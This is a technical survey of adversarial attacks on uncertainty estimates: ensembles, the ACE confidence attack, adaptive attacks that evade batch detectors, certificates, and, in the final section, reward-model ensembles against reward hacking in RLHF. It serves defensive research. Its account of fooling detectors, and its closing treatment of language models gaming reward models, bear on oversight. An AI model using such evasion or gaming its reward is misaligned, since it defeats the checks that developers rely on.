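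A feature can be both predictive and fragile. As a simplified example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph averages 0.01 above some middle level in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single value is almost useless for identifying the class, but the average of all the values has a standard deviation of only 0.0036, so classifying by that average is correct 99.7 percent of the time. Lowering every value by 0.02, or about 5 steps out of 255, would cause any network that relies on this average to mistake a typical image of the first class for one of the second. Every member of an ensemble could make this mistake with its usual confidence.

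Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features alone are enough to train a classifier. They chose a new class for each training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the labels looked wrong, since an image labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

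| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something from the altered images that also works on natural ones. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the small changes could carry traces of robust features, which would explain a little of the accuracy in the random version. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog is labeled a cat. The visible features are then consistently paired with the wrong label, which should lower accuracy on natural images.

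To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally, attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled the ones that had learned most from these images. Five designs are a small sample, but Preetum Nakkiran's work supports the same explanation. He constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. His result also shows, as Ilyas and colleagues accept, that some adversarial examples do not exploit shared features.

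*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) compared five models that detect malicious network traffic, and also found that attacks transferred more often between models whose fragile features overlapped more. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a defender may struggle to give each network different fragile features without also changing what the network learns about the visible object.

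### How often attacks transfer

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, but far from always. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and need a very similar source network. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen network.

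These limits help the ensemble when an attacker has only one substitute network. If the attack fools two of the five members, the members will disagree and the system can abstain. Carlini and Wagner achieved much higher transfer rates against dropout, but their attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change to the input.

Attacks can transfer better between networks that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image pairs of networks were sensitive to. In pairs that included an ordinary network, these parts barely overlapped and attacks transferred poorly. In pairs of adversarially trained networks, they consistently overlapped, even when the networks' designs differed, and attacks transferred better. Plain PGD then worked about as well as a method designed for transfer.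 *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks built on adversarially trained networks transferred much better than attacks built on ordinary ones.

*RobustBlack* (2024) found that using an adversarially trained source makes attacks on ordinary networks less effective. The main comparison in *Defense That Attacks* used adversarially trained targets, so the two results are compatible if attacks transfer best between networks with the same kind of training. If they do, adversarial training could make each member of an ensemble harder to fool while making an attack on one member more likely to fool the rest.

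### Training networks to disagree

If shared weaknesses cause the problem, a defender can try to remove them through training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained all the members of an ensemble together and rewarded them for favouring different wrong classes. They left the correct class out of the diversity measure because accurate networks have to agree on it.

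For each training image, they took the probabilities that a member gave to the wrong classes and scaled this list to length one. With the lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity of the ensemble is

D = det(MᵀM)

It is zero if any two members divide their remaining probability in the same proportions, and one if no two members give any probability to the same wrong class. Training minimized

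Σ Lₖ − α H(p̄) − β ln D

where Lₖ is the usual loss of member k and H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The entropy term is necessary because otherwise the best solution gives the correct class a probability of one, leaving nothing to divide among the wrong classes.

This method trains the networks to disagree even on ordinary training images. Pang and colleagues used three networks, ten classes and α = 2. By their formula, the ideal solution gives the correct class a probability of about 0.59, and each network spreads the rest over its own three wrong classes. The mutual information on a training image would then be 0.45 nats, which is more than for two networks that contradict each other with outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A defender could therefore no longer treat high mutual information as a sign of an unfamiliar image.

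Pang and colleagues reported that the ensemble's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.56 percent, although each network was less accurate on its own. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5 out of 255), accuracy rose from 23.4 percent for an ordinary ensemble to 48.4 percent. With changes of up to 0.02, it rose from 6.6 to 30.4 percent. They also found that attacks transferred less between members, and that the diversity measure could help detect images altered by larger, standard attacks.

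*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested the released CIFAR-10 ensemble with the same limit of 0.01. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
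| That attack repeated several times | 0% |

The first change alone nearly halved the accuracy, probably because the original steps were too short. PGD starts from a random point within the allowed range, so a colour value can start up to 2ε from the far end of its range, but ten steps of ε/10 can move it only ε. The last two rows use an attack by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image.

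Two other ensembles failed in the same re-evaluation, both under input changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). In the first, each network learned a different two-way split of the classes, and the ensemble chose the class whose expected pattern of answers best matched the networks' outputs. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57 percent, but a better attack reduced this to below 5 percent. The second took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. Its accuracy fell to 1.5 percent under 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three outputs.

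These tests measured accuracy, not uncertainty. When an attack fools two of three networks, the majority vote can be wrong, but a system that abstains when its members disagree would catch the error. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves open, as an exercise for the reader, whether the ensemble with different divisions would be more robust if it answered only when every network's output matched the pattern for the class. The earlier *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) comes closer to an answer because it tested a combination of several detectors. An attack designed for the combination defeated it with small changes, and combining the detectors gave little more protection than using one.

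The approach of Pang and colleagues rewards networks for giving different answers on training images but doesn't control how they respond to an attack. Later diversity methods address this gap. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes one method that tries to reduce the overlap between the changes that fool each network, and another that trains each network on images made to attack the others. Such methods make an attack on one network less likely to fool the others, but an input that fools all of them may still exist.

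### An attack that leaves every label unchanged

An attacker can also ruin selective prediction without causing any new errors. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack called ACE that makes a model less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones. In one example, a network correctly labels a picture of a tank and mistakes a pair of binoculars for a tank. The network is initially more confident about the real tank, but the attack reverses that order.

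For an image x with true label y and predicted label ŷ, let κ(x) be the model's confidence in ŷ, usually its softmax probability. The attack computes the sign of the gradient, η = sign(∇κ(x)), and takes one step:

x′ = x − εη if ŷ = y

x′ = x + εη if ŷ ≠ y

If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, the attack leaves the image unchanged. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so a defender who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack.

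Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on five kinds of network that classify ImageNet photographs, and on deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They ranked the images by confidence, let the model abstain on the least confident ones, and averaged the error rate on the rest over all levels of abstention. The table shows the results for a single ResNet-50 and for ensembles of them when the attacker knows the whole model. The last two columns, calculated from each model's overall error rate e, show the average error for a random ranking, which is e, and for a ranking that puts every wrong answer first, which is e(1 + ln(1/e)).

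| Model | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% | 22.8% | 56.5% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 22.4% | 55.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 55.6% |

Ensembles clearly helped against the smaller change of 0.0005, where their rankings remained better than random and the single network's did not. But that change is only about an eighth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so saving the image would erase it. At 0.005, just over one step, even the ensemble of ten came close to the worst possible ranking. For another network, EfficientNet, nearly all of the most confident 20 percent of answers were wrong at this strength.

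The attack also transferred. Following earlier work on transfer, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked several substitute networks at once, which makes an attack more likely to work on an unseen network. With other ResNet-50 networks as substitutes, they raised the average error of the five-member ensemble to 27.9 percent at ε = 0.005. With substitutes of different designs, the error reached only 18.2 percent at the same ε, still better than a random ranking would give, but it rose to 29.1 percent at ε = 0.05.

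Dropout gave no clear protection when the attacker knew the model. For MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes, an attack at ε = 0.005 raised the average error from 9.5 to 62.3 percent, close to the worst possible figure of about 64. This attack targeted the softmax output with dropout switched off, and it did more damage than one aimed at the predictive entropy of the dropout passes. Ranking the images by the variance between passes, an epistemic measure, didn't help either. With that ranking, the attack raised the average error from 12.0 to 62.4 percent.

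SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain, had the same weakness. In a version for CIFAR-10, the error rate on the images it answered rose from 0.67 to 8.29 percent.

ACE uses the true label of every image to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence, and an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images may not have those labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to supply them. They also point out that some attackers don't care which predictions are correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal. The two-stage attack by Feng and colleagues doesn't need true labels because it uses the model's original prediction as the label.

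Because ACE creates no new errors, the damage also depends on how many mistakes the model already makes. The ImageNet models in the table had error rates of about 22 to 24 percent. For a model with an error rate of 1 percent, even the worst possible ranking would have an average error of only 5.6 percent.

These ensemble results date from 2021 and come from a single-step attack. Galil and El-Yaniv expected an iterative version to be stronger. In 2025, Arce and colleagues still described attacks designed to manipulate Bayesian uncertainty as rare, citing ACE and the attack by Feng and colleagues among the exceptions. Neither Arce's group nor Feng's tested deep ensembles. The transfer studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether networks gave wrong labels, but not whether an ensemble would have been uncertain about them. It therefore remains unclear how well newer ensembles would resist a strong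 attack on both the label and the uncertainty.

### Making good inputs look uncertain

An attacker could use only the half of ACE that makes correct answers look uncertain. The system would then abstain when it didn't need to. For example, a hospital's classifier would send doctors scans that it could have handled. If the defender responds by raising the uncertainty threshold, the system will also answer more of the inputs it gets wrong.

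This attack can be weaker than one that changes the label, because it only has to move an image towards the boundary between classes. It may be especially easy against an ensemble. To hide an error, the attacker has to make all the members predict the same wrong class, but changing one member's prediction is enough to raise the uncertainty. In the example with five networks, one differing prediction raised the predictive entropy from zero to 0.50 nats. This sensitivity helps an ensemble detect a partly successful attack, but it also lets an attacker trigger false alarms.

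When a system penalizes uncertainty, false alarms can change which option it chooses. Suppose option A has a predicted score of 10, option B has a score of 8, and both have an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 1, the penalized scores are 9 and 7, so the system chooses A. If an attacker raises A's uncertainty to 4 and changes nothing else, A's penalized score falls to 6 and the system chooses B.

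## Models trained or certified against the attack

Most of the networks described so far learned only from ordinary inputs, so nothing in their training encouraged uncertainty about attacked ones. A defender can train the network on attacked inputs too, or try to prove that no attack within a certain distance of the original input will succeed. Both approaches can make a network more accurate under attack. Their effect on uncertainty is less clear, because few researchers have tested it against an attacker who tries to make the network more certain of wrong answers.

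### Adversarial training with random weights

Adversarial training replaces training images with attacked versions of themselves. It looks for the weights w that solve

minimize over w: E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, w) ]

where δ ranges over the allowed changes. At each training step, the program runs an attack such as PGD to find a change that increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, describes adversarial training as the only defence without a proof that had held up over time. The best such network for CIFAR-10 in 2021, without extra training data, was about 79 percent accurate when an attacker could change each colour value by 4/255.

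Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with variational inference. If q is the approximate posterior over the weights and p is the prior, training minimizes

Σ max over δ of E_q[ L(x + δ, y, w) ] + KL(q ‖ p)

The program alternates between changing the images to increase the error and changing q to reduce it. Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another collection of photographs in ten classes) and part of ImageNet, and reported a significant improvement over adversarial training alone.

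Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, traced the improvement on STL-10 to a weak attack. Each PGD step in the original evaluation followed the gradient of one newly drawn network, as in Gal and Smith's test of HMC. Zimmermann averaged the gradients of several drawn networks at each step and retuned the ordinary adversarial training, which gave a stronger baseline than Liu and colleagues had used. The table shows accuracy on STL-10. The two attacks are the same for the ordinary network because its weights are fixed.

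| Training | Clean images | Changes up to 0.035, one draw per step | Changes up to 0.035, averaged | Changes up to 0.07, one draw per step | Changes up to 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

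Against the original attack, random weights seem to add 7 to 10 percentage points. Against the averaged attack, Adv-BNN does slightly worse than the ordinary network. Training on the averaged attack put the Bayesian network ahead by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but Zimmermann thought that such a small lead might come from the choice of training settings. It also removed Adv-BNN's advantage on clean images. The Bayesian part therefore contributed little, at least on STL-10. (Problems in the released code kept Zimmermann from checking the other datasets.)

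Even the corrected figures may be too favourable to the Bayesian networks, because averaging the gradients of separate losses is a weaker attack than the one Feng and colleagues recommend. The figures also measure only accuracy, not whether the networks were uncertain about the images they got wrong.

### Training against an uncertain attacker

Standard adversarial training prepares a network for one worst-case attack on each image. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, treat the attack as uncertain too. They describe the attacker by a distribution p(x′ | x, w), the probability that someone who starts with input x, and may know the weights w, submits x′ instead. During training, the likelihood of a label y becomes

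E[ p(y | x′, w) ], averaged over x′ drawn from p(x′ | x, w)

The posterior then favours networks that give the right label across the range of expected attacks. If all the probability is on one worst-case attack and one setting of the weights, the method reduces to adversarial training.

Arce and colleagues also tried to correct predictions after training. Given an input x′, their method averages the network's predictions for the training images, weighting each image by the probability that an attacker would have turned it into x′. This takes a lot of storage and computation because the defender has to keep the whole training set available and compare every new input with it.

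They tested these defences on small variational networks for MNIST. The attacker had full access to the network and could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 2 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 0.07. The last two columns of the table give the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true digit. Lower values are better.

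| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Negative log-likelihood, clean | Negative log-likelihood, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
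| Correction after training | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Adding noise to the one-step attacks greatly changed accuracy. However, the baseline was weak, since many researchers use multi-step attacks for adversarial training. The mixture also included PGD, one of the attacks used in the test.

The uncertainty results are much worse than the accuracy results. A model that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a negative log-likelihood of ln 10, or 2.30. Every defence in the table did worse than that under PGD, even though the attack targeted only the label. The network trained on the mixture classified about 70 percent of the images correctly, and the negative log-likelihood of a correct answer can't exceed 2.30. The average on the images it got wrong must therefore have been at least 4.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1.5 percent or less for the true digit.

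Arce and colleagues also tested attacks on entropy, but most of these raised it. Their version of PGD+ used 25 steps to change the label and 25 to increase the entropy. The network trained on the mixture was 87 percent accurate under this attack, compared with 70 percent under plain PGD. An attacker who wants a confident error must lower the entropy, so this test was easier than it may appear.

One experiment by Arce and colleagues did lower the entropy of wrong answers. They combined equal numbers of digits and pictures of clothing, raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the clothing, then had the network reject the half with the highest entropy. The networks trained on the mixture or against the second network had the highest accuracy on the remaining images at every attack strength. The paper shows these results only as curves, but the ranking suggests that training against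 a range of attacks gives some protection even when the attacker targets the uncertainty estimate.

In regression, both the predictions and their uncertainty estimates degraded less under attack. On wine-quality data, PGD raised an undefended network's root mean squared error from 0.75 to 15.19 and its negative log-likelihood from 1.16 to about 149. For a network trained against generated attacks, the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.90 and the negative log-likelihood from 1.22 to 1.34.

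### Restoring uncertainty in CLIP

Ordinary attacks on the label leave CLIP more confident on most datasets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* also describes a training method meant to correct this. The method takes CLIP's similarity score sₖ for each class k, which lies between −1 and 1, and turns it into an amount of evidence:

αₖ = exp((sₖ + 1) / 0.07)

These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the total evidence, and the distribution narrows as the total evidence grows. With C classes and total evidence A, the study measures epistemic uncertainty as C / (A + C). This measure substitutes for disagreement between networks, since it comes from the output of a single network.

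The training objective is

L(x′, y) + λ KL( Dir(α(x′)) ‖ Dir(α(x)) )

where x′ is the attacked version of x. The KL term penalizes the network when the attack changes either the balance of evidence between classes or the total amount. Matching only the predicted probabilities would leave the total free to change. The researchers trained the network on a reduced version of ImageNet with two-step PGD, and tested it on 16 datasets with AutoAttack, both at 1/255:

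| Training objective | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Error on attacked images | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Error, plus matching of probabilities | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| Error, plus matching of Dirichlet distributions | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Most of the improvement under attack came from adversarial training, while matching the Dirichlet distributions mainly recovered accuracy on clean images. The matching also meant that attacked images more often had higher entropy than clean ones. The method failed on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for training on the error alone. The study's explanation is that CLIP handled such images poorly before the training, so there was little useful structure to preserve.

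The attacker in these tests had full access to the trained network. But PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, AutoAttack and two other collections of strong attacks all targeted the label and had no term for lowering the uncertainty. The improvement in entropy was therefore measured only against attacks that ignore the uncertainty estimate, and adding such a term might reverse it.

Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales had earlier used Dirichlet distributions for a similar purpose in their Prior Networks, introduced in 2018. They trained a network to output a narrow distribution for familiar inputs and a wide one for unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, they also trained it to output a wide distribution for attacked images, so that an attacker would have to change the label without producing a wide distribution. Such attacks were still possible, but Malinin and Gales reported that they took more computation than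 attacks on dropout networks or networks with standard adversarial training.

### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that covers every input within some distance ε of a given input. For a Bayesian model, the quantity to bound is the averaged prediction. Suppose a defender can prove that network m never gives the true class y a probability below lₘ in this neighbourhood. With M networks, every x′ in the neighbourhood then satisfies

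p̄(y | x′) ≥ (1/M) Σ lₘ

If the average of the lower bounds is above one half, no attack within the distance can change the label. For example, lower bounds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average to 0.6, so the prediction is safe even if an attack can make one of the three networks predict the wrong label.

A defender can find such bounds by tracking the range of possible values through the network. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. To cover a continuous posterior, the defender must also allow a range for each weight. If the weight lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the product lies between 0.6 and 1.5, and later layers may widen the range further.

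Covering most of the posterior is harder for larger networks. Suppose the weights have independent normal distributions and the defender allows four standard deviations on either side of each mean. With 1,000 weights, all the weights of a randomly drawn network fall within their ranges 94 percent of the time, but with 100,000 weights they do so only 0.2 percent of the time. Wider ranges would cover more of the posterior but loosen the bounds, possibly so much that the certificate is useless.

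Certifying a Gaussian process doesn't require ranges for individual weights, and Blaas and colleagues used this to bound how far its predicted probabilities could move. Randomized smoothing gives another kind of certificate without requiring a posterior. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the predictions. This vote provably stays the same if the image changes by less than a certain distance. Smoothing can reduce accuracy on clean images, and Arce and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy of their post-training correction to a similar effect.

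A certificate for selective prediction would have to show that every input in the neighbourhood either gets the right label or has uncertainty above the threshold. Tramèr shows how to build a detector with this guarantee from a robust classifier. The detector returns the classifier's label for an input if that label is the same everywhere within ε/2 of the input, and abstains otherwise.

This detector protects against changes of up to ε, twice the distance over which the classifier is robust. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by ε to x′, and the detector accepts a wrong label there. The classifier must then give that wrong label everywhere within ε/2 of x′, including at the midpoint between x and x′. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust around x.

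The extra distance lowers accuracy on clean images, because the detector also abstains on a clean image if any input within ε/2 gets a different label. Its accuracy on clean images is therefore only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. A classifier that was 79 percent accurate under attacks of 4/255 would give a detector that was robust on 79 percent of images at 8/255 but labelled only 79 percent of clean images correctly. In practice, the defender would use a certificate to check the neighbourhood, and since certificates can fail to confirm that a safe input is safe, the detector may abstain even more often.

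### Why a strong detector would be surprising

Tramèr's main theorem covers the opposite direction, from detectors to classifiers. A detector returns either a label or an abstention, so any model that abstains above an uncertainty threshold qualifies. The detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every perturbation of size up to ε, either gives the right label or abstains. The requirement on clean images excludes a detector that abstains on everything.

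Suppose a detector makes errors on a fraction a of clean images and is not robust on a fraction b at distance ε. Then, by the theorem, one can build a classifier that never abstains and has an error rate of at most a on clean images and at most b under attacks of up to ε/2.

The classifier works as follows for an input x′:

1. If the detector returns a label for x′, use that label.
2. Otherwise, search within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts, and use its label.
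3. If there is no such input, choose a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x′. The search will find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector labels it correctly. Any other input the search might find is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is within ε of x. If the detector accepts an input that close to x, its label is right.

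The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code can correct about half as many errors as it can detect. The halving is unavoidable in this construction because the attack accounts for half the distance and the search accounts for the other half.

The classifier would be far too slow to use, because step 2 searches a neighbourhood with thousands of dimensions for an accepted input, and no efficient method is certain to find one for a neural network. In practice, the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector is robust on 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, a classifier exists that is 90 percent accurate under attacks of 4/255. In 2021, the best known figure for classifiers was about 79 percent, so the detector would imply a large advance in robust classification.

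Tramèr argues that a detector that strong should surprise researchers as much as a classifier that strong, even if the classifier has unlimited computing time. Nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, he says, and the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

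The theorem doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible, or that they are as hard to compute as robust classifiers. Robust classification is computationally hard on some artificial tasks under standard cryptographic assumptions, but these hardness results don't carry over to detection. The check also requires a specific distance ε, and there is none when a program can choose any input.

For certified defences, the theory matches practice closely. One certified CIFAR-10 detector had a provable error rate within 3 percent of the rate from Tramèr's construction applied to the best certified classifier. The option to abstain added almost nothing beyond the factor of two in distance.

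### Testing a batch instead of a single image

A defender can avoid Tramèr's barrier by looking for signs of attack across many inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. Its two measures of "uncertainty", which don't use a posterior, are how widely the classifier's inner activations spread across a set of images and how much they vary when the detector adds random noise to each image.

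The detector combines the differences between the batch and the reference set into a single score. To set a threshold, it repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random, and recalculates the score. It raises an alarm if the original score is higher than 95 percent of the recalculated ones. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the false alarm rate is provably at most 5 percent.

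Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255. They then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector, with an objective that increased the classifier's error while lowering the detector's score. These are the detection rates:

| Images in the batch | Spread only, PGD | Spread only, adaptive attack | Combined score, PGD | Combined score, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
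| 10 | 100% | 19% | 100% | 82% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

The spread alone detected PGD perfectly, but an attacker who targeted it could hide most of the difference in a small batch. The response to noise was a weaker signal against PGD, with a detection rate of 49 percent for ten images, but that rate fell only to 39 percent under the adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker finds it harder to remove this sensitivity to noise while keeping the label wrong. As with other defences, a stronger attack on the combined score might evade detection more often.

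Detection also depends on how many images the attacker changes. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, the combined score detected 90 percent of batches in which 20 images were attacked, but only 35 percent of those in which 10 were. When all 50 images were attacked but the changes were only 2/255, it detected about 76 percent. A program that submits many altered inputs in a row would probably trigger the alarm, but an attacker who has prepared one harmful image elsewhere can hide it among ordinary traffic.

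## Ensembles of reward models for language models

A program that optimizes a language model's responses can make large changes to them, whereas most attacks on images make only small ones. One proposed safeguard is to score each response with an ensemble of reward models and penalize disagreement between them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this nearly eliminated overoptimization. Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) described in *Helping or Herding?* bad responses that every member of their ensembles overrated.

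### How optimization lowers true quality

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x, y), which is meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

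A lead of one point therefore means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95 percent.

Developers then use the reward model in place of people. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the program changes the language model's weights so that it writes higher-scoring responses, usually through many small updates with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The objective normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

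r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the KL divergence between the new model π and the original one. Researchers use this divergence to measure how far the optimization has gone. For best-of-n sampling it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.4 nats for 12,500 samples. Training with PPO can move the model much further from the original.

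As optimization continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality often rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking. The training pairs cover a limited range of responses, and optimizing for high scores leads to responses outside that range that the reward model overrates.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimization in 2023 using a large "gold" reward model instead of paying people to judge every response. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then used the gold model to score responses optimized against the smaller models. According to Coste and colleagues, overoptimization persisted at every size of reward model and training set, although larger ones reduced it.

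### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores of M reward models into one:

mean: r̄ = (1/M) Σ r_m

minimum: min r_m

penalized mean: r̄ − λ (1/M) Σ (r_m − r̄)²

The penalized mean subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean, so it penalizes uncertainty. The table shows the results of applying the rules to three invented responses, with three reward models and λ = 0.5.

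| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model overrates it | 1 | 6, 1, 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| All models are about right | 2.5 | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |
| All models overrate it | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

If only the first two responses were available, the mean would pick the bad one, while the other two rules would pick the good one. Coste and colleagues point out that the minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Every model overrates the last response, and all three rules rank it first.

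Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model could add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. A member that added a large negative constant would always set the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂), which pulls the average of each pair of scores towards zero for every member.

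### Reports of success

Coste and colleagues followed the method of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, learned from these labels. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

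With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the minimum and the penalized mean showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. After 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules had reduced it but not removed it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without notably lowering the final quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to prevent it, which clearly lowered the final quality.

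Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimized the mean reward, but only about 20 percent when it optimized the penalized mean. Optimizing the mean had led to responses that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the computing resources such ensembles need. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained network unchanged and trains only a small correction to its weights, so five reward models can share one large network. The corrections tended to be too similar, which made disagreement between the reward models less informative. The team therefore stacked part of each model's correction into one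 matrix and trained the models to give that matrix a high nuclear norm, a measure that rises as the matrix's rows become less alike.

Their penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one rule may not suit the other.

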